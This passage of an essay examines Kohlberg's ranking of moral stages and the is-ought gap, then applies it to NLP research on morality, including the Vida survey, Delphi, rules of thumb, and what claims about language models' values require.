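Interviews could establish only the third step, and that step can't support the conclusion on its own. People tend to lose their hearing for high notes before low ones, but that order doesn't make deafness an improvement. Kohlberg's ranking rests on his definition of morality, so a Christian who thinks that morality is mainly about love could accept every result from his interviews and still reject the ranking.

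The philosopher William Alston objected that the definition doesn't lead to justice. He argued that a judgment based on "racial destiny" can be just as prescriptive as one based on Kohlberg's principle. Kohlberg replied that nobody in his studies had held such a belief as a universal principle, and that Hitler didn't intend Nazi morality to guide Jews. Crysdale answers that the Nazis did prescribe how all non-Jews should relate to all Jews, and had a nation's support.

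Alston seems to have the stronger argument. What Kohlberg's interviewees believed is another descriptive fact, and Kohlberg admitted that it didn't prove that nobody could hold an unjust principle consistently. He fell back on the claim that no philosopher had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice. That is a fair challenge to other philosophers, but it isn't a psychological finding.

A more modest argument for ranking the stages relies on Kohlberg's comparisons of each stage with the one before, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* emphasises. At each step, people keep most of what worked in their old way of reasoning and add something it lacked. Stage 4, for example, adds a concern for society to Stage 3's concern with good motives. To call this an improvement, we only have to assume that it is better to consider more of what is relevant. This is still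 a normative premise, but few people would reject it.

The modest argument works best for the lower stages. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, Habermas (1990) accepts a natural sequence up to the conventional level. But as Thomas McCarthy explains in the book's introduction, Habermas thinks the order of the postconventional stages depends mainly on moral philosophy. The evidence for Stage 6 also proved too thin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this left two rival sets of principles at the top of the scale, one concerned with people's welfare and the other with respect for individual liberty. Philosophers have debated the two for centuries.

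Ranking also affects how researchers explain disagreement. Kohlberg thought that most moral differences between cultures were differences in development. When children of the Atayal, an indigenous people of Taiwan, developed more slowly on his scale, he blamed their "somewhat cognitively impoverished culture". Crysdale objects that he didn't consider whether the Atayal had different criteria of right and wrong that deserved attention. A researcher who only describes moral views can also make mistakes about the Atayal, but has no scale for ranking their children below children in Chicago.

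By 1984 Kohlberg had weakened his claims, accepting that he had to defend the philosophical ones with philosophical arguments, which evidence could complement but not prove. He kept Stage 6 as a speculative ideal. Evidence still matters on this view. For example, if people who reached Stage 5 regularly returned to Stage 4 after reflection, it would be harder to argue that Stage 5 is more adequate.

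### Undefined terms in NLP

Kohlberg knew that he was moving from describing moral views to ranking them. In natural language processing (NLP), it is often hard to tell whether researchers have done the same, because they don't define their terms. Vida and colleagues found that 61 of the 92 papers they surveyed define none of the moral terms they use. Two annotators checked the survey's coding on a sample of 25 papers, and agreement was 0.707 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the count could be a little off.

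The definitions that do exist differ, even among papers that use MFT. One paper defines morality as principles for distinguishing right from wrong, and another as a system of values that determines what is admissible within a social group. Slavery was admissible in many societies, so the second definition would count acceptance of slavery as part of their morality, while the first might not. Two student projects from 2021 give nearly the same definition, "the abstract motivations that drive our opinions and actions", one for personal values and the other for moral values. Many personal values, such as Schwartz's hedonism and achievement, aren't moral ones.

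Vida and colleagues also criticise a 2016 paper for calling MFT an ethical framework. In philosophy, an ethical theory explains which acts are right and why. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character of the person acting. MFT is a psychological theory about where people's moral judgments come from. Someone who mistakes it for an ethical theory could easily conclude that an act is wrong because it violates a foundation, when MFT implies only that many people will feel it is wrong.

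### Delphi and rules of thumb

The survey lists eleven papers that describe their work as applied or descriptive ethics but present models that judge new situations. The best known is about Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on people's moral judgments in 2021. Delphi attracted enough attention that the *New York Times* asked whether a machine can learn morality. In 2022 Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi, partly because its judgments were normative although its creators had set out to do descriptive ethics.

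That descriptive aim suggests a reply. Jiang's team treated morality as "socially constructed expectations about acceptability and preference". If Delphi models those expectations, its answer "it's wrong" could be a claim about people, short for "people would say it's wrong".

Whether the reply works depends on what a model tells its users. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people think it is wrong to read a teenager's diary, and a mother then asks about reading her son's messages. A model could give her three kinds of answer:

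- **A report:** "70 out of 100 people thought it was wrong to read a teenager's diary."
- **A prediction:** "About 70% of people would probably think this was wrong too."
- **A verdict:** "It's wrong."

The prediction may be wrong, because people might feel differently about phones, but it is descriptive, like the report. The verdict doesn't show that the answer came from a poll or that 30 people disagreed. A mother who wants to know what to do will probably take it as advice. Treating the 70% as a reason why reading the messages is wrong would be the Gallup poll fallacy that Kohlberg and Power describe.

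Vida and colleagues are right to object to verdicts, but their objection seems too broad when it also covers predictions. In the title of one of the eleven papers, Areej Alhassan and colleagues describe their task as predicting "the moral judgement of the crowd". This task is descriptive if the researchers present the result as the crowd's opinion.

Even a prediction needs to specify whose opinion it concerns. Of the surveyed papers, 32 use Twitter data and nine use Reddit, and both sites attract mostly male users from the United States. About three quarters of the 33 papers that specify a language specify English. A prediction that "people would say it's wrong" may therefore mean that American men on Reddit would say so, and women or people in other countries might well disagree.

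Some of the data behind such models doesn't rest on any named theory. The survey found 17 papers that mention neither moral psychology nor moral philosophy. Researchers often collect rules of thumb instead, which are short everyday norms such as "You shouldn't read other people's diaries". These are easy to write and cover situations that a list of five foundations would miss. But a rule of thumb prescribes behavior, whereas the label "care" only identifies a concern. A model that learns to write such rules will produce moral judgments unless its developers present its output as something people believe.

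Rules of thumb also conflict. "Keep your friends' secrets" and "Warn people who are in danger" are both sensible, but someone whose friend has confided a plan to hurt his brother can't follow both. Without a theory, a developer has no principled way to choose and will probably end up with whichever rule the training data favours.

### What follows from a label

The same distinction applies to claims about language models. Each conclusion in the table goes beyond the finding next to it, except the first:

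| Finding | Conclusion | What else the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators label a text "purity" | The text appeals to purity | Only that the labels are accurate |
| A model gives Stage 6 reasons | It is more moral than a model that gives Stage 4 reasons | Stage 6 reasons are morally better, and giving better reasons makes a model more moral |
| A model judges disloyalty less severely than Americans do | It is biased | The model ought to judge disloyalty as severely as Americans do |
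| A model ranks power above benevolence | It has bad values | Benevolence ought to come first |

The second row depends on two premises, and Kohlberg's normative claim is only the first of them. In *The Character of Moral Development*, the philosopher Dwight Boyd defends Kohlberg's theory but insists that the stages describe patterns of judgment, not types of person. He calls talk of "the stage six person" confused and sometimes morally pernicious. If it is a mistake to classify people by stage, it is at least as much a mistake to classify language models that way, since, as Neuman and colleagues point out, they have no childhood in which to develop.

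The third row depends on what "biased" means. If it only means "different from Americans", the finding is enough. But people usually mean that the model has a fault its developer should fix, and to show that, they need to know the right amount of loyalty, which MFT doesn't specify. Human averages don't provide it either, because they differ between populations. Egyptians, for example, score much higher for purity than the Irish, so a model that scored halfway between them would be too low by Egyptian standards and too high by Irish ones.

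The missing premise can come from outside MFT. A company might promise that its assistant will treat conservative and liberal users alike, or a government might require it. A researcher could then use MFT to check whether the assistant gives as much weight to appeals to loyalty as to appeals to care. If it didn't, a complaint would be legitimate on the basis of that promise or law.

### Should researchers build on ethical theories?

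Vida and colleagues recommend that researchers build established ethical approaches into systems that explore ethical theories, name the theories and philosophical terms they rely on, and use words such as "morality", "ethics" and "values" consistently. The last two recommendations are easy to accept. A paragraph of definitions takes little effort to write, and it would have shown readers whether the student projects were about personal values or moral ones.

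Basing the work on an ethical theory is the harder option. It would address the is-ought problem by supplying the missing "ought", but ethical theories conflict, as Vida and colleagues acknowledge, and none is universally accepted. Few researchers have tried this approach. Only 26 of the 92 papers mention an ethical theory, and only 16 go into any detail.

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse whether his son has forgiven him, and the son has told her that he hasn't. A consequentialist would probably tell her to lie, since that would comfort the man and might harm nobody. A strict deontologist would tell her not to. A virtue ethicist would ask what a good nurse would do, and might find that kindness and honesty conflict. Vida and colleagues hope for language models that are consistent with widely accepted ethical theories, but no answer to this man is consistent with all of them.

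Developers could choose one theory, but the model's verdicts would then be justified only for people who accept it. Combining several would require developers to decide how much weight each deserves, which is another moral question. Even a single principle, such as Kant's that we must treat people as ends and not merely as means, may not settle a case like Heinz's. Crysdale points out that if Heinz steals the drug, he uses the druggist as a means of saving his wife, and if he doesn't, the druggist uses him as a means of making a profit.

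The recommendation is more promising for models that don't give verdicts. A model could explain that a consequentialist would probably approve of the nurse's lie and a strict deontologist wouldn't. This is a claim about what the theories imply, so philosophers could check it without first agreeing on which theory is true. Unlike the verdict "it's wrong", the explanation would also show the nurse what her decision depends on.

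### When no verdict is needed

Many NLP researchers who use MFT or Schwartz's values don't need an ethical theory. They can find out whether opponents of a vaccine mandate write more about liberty or about purity without deciding whether the mandate is right. This makes the results more useful, because supporters and opponents of the mandate can both accept them. It also lets historians study views they find appalling. For example, they can label a pamphlet defending slavery "authority" to record how its author argued, without excusing him.

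Describing moral views still requires philosophical choices. Boyd quotes Kohlberg's warning that without some philosophical definition of morality, the study of moral development becomes the study of "all valuing". Text researchers also choose a definition when they decide whether a post about ambition counts as moral language. They can do this without judging the post's author, but they should explain their definition, since a different one would give them a different set of posts.

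Acting on the labels still requires a moral judgment. Suppose a social media company notices that posts its classifier labels "purity" attract many complaints, and decides to show them to fewer people. The classifier may be perfectly accurate, and the complaints show how users react, but the company still needs a reason why those posts deserve a smaller audience. It will have to defend that reason to the people who wrote the posts.
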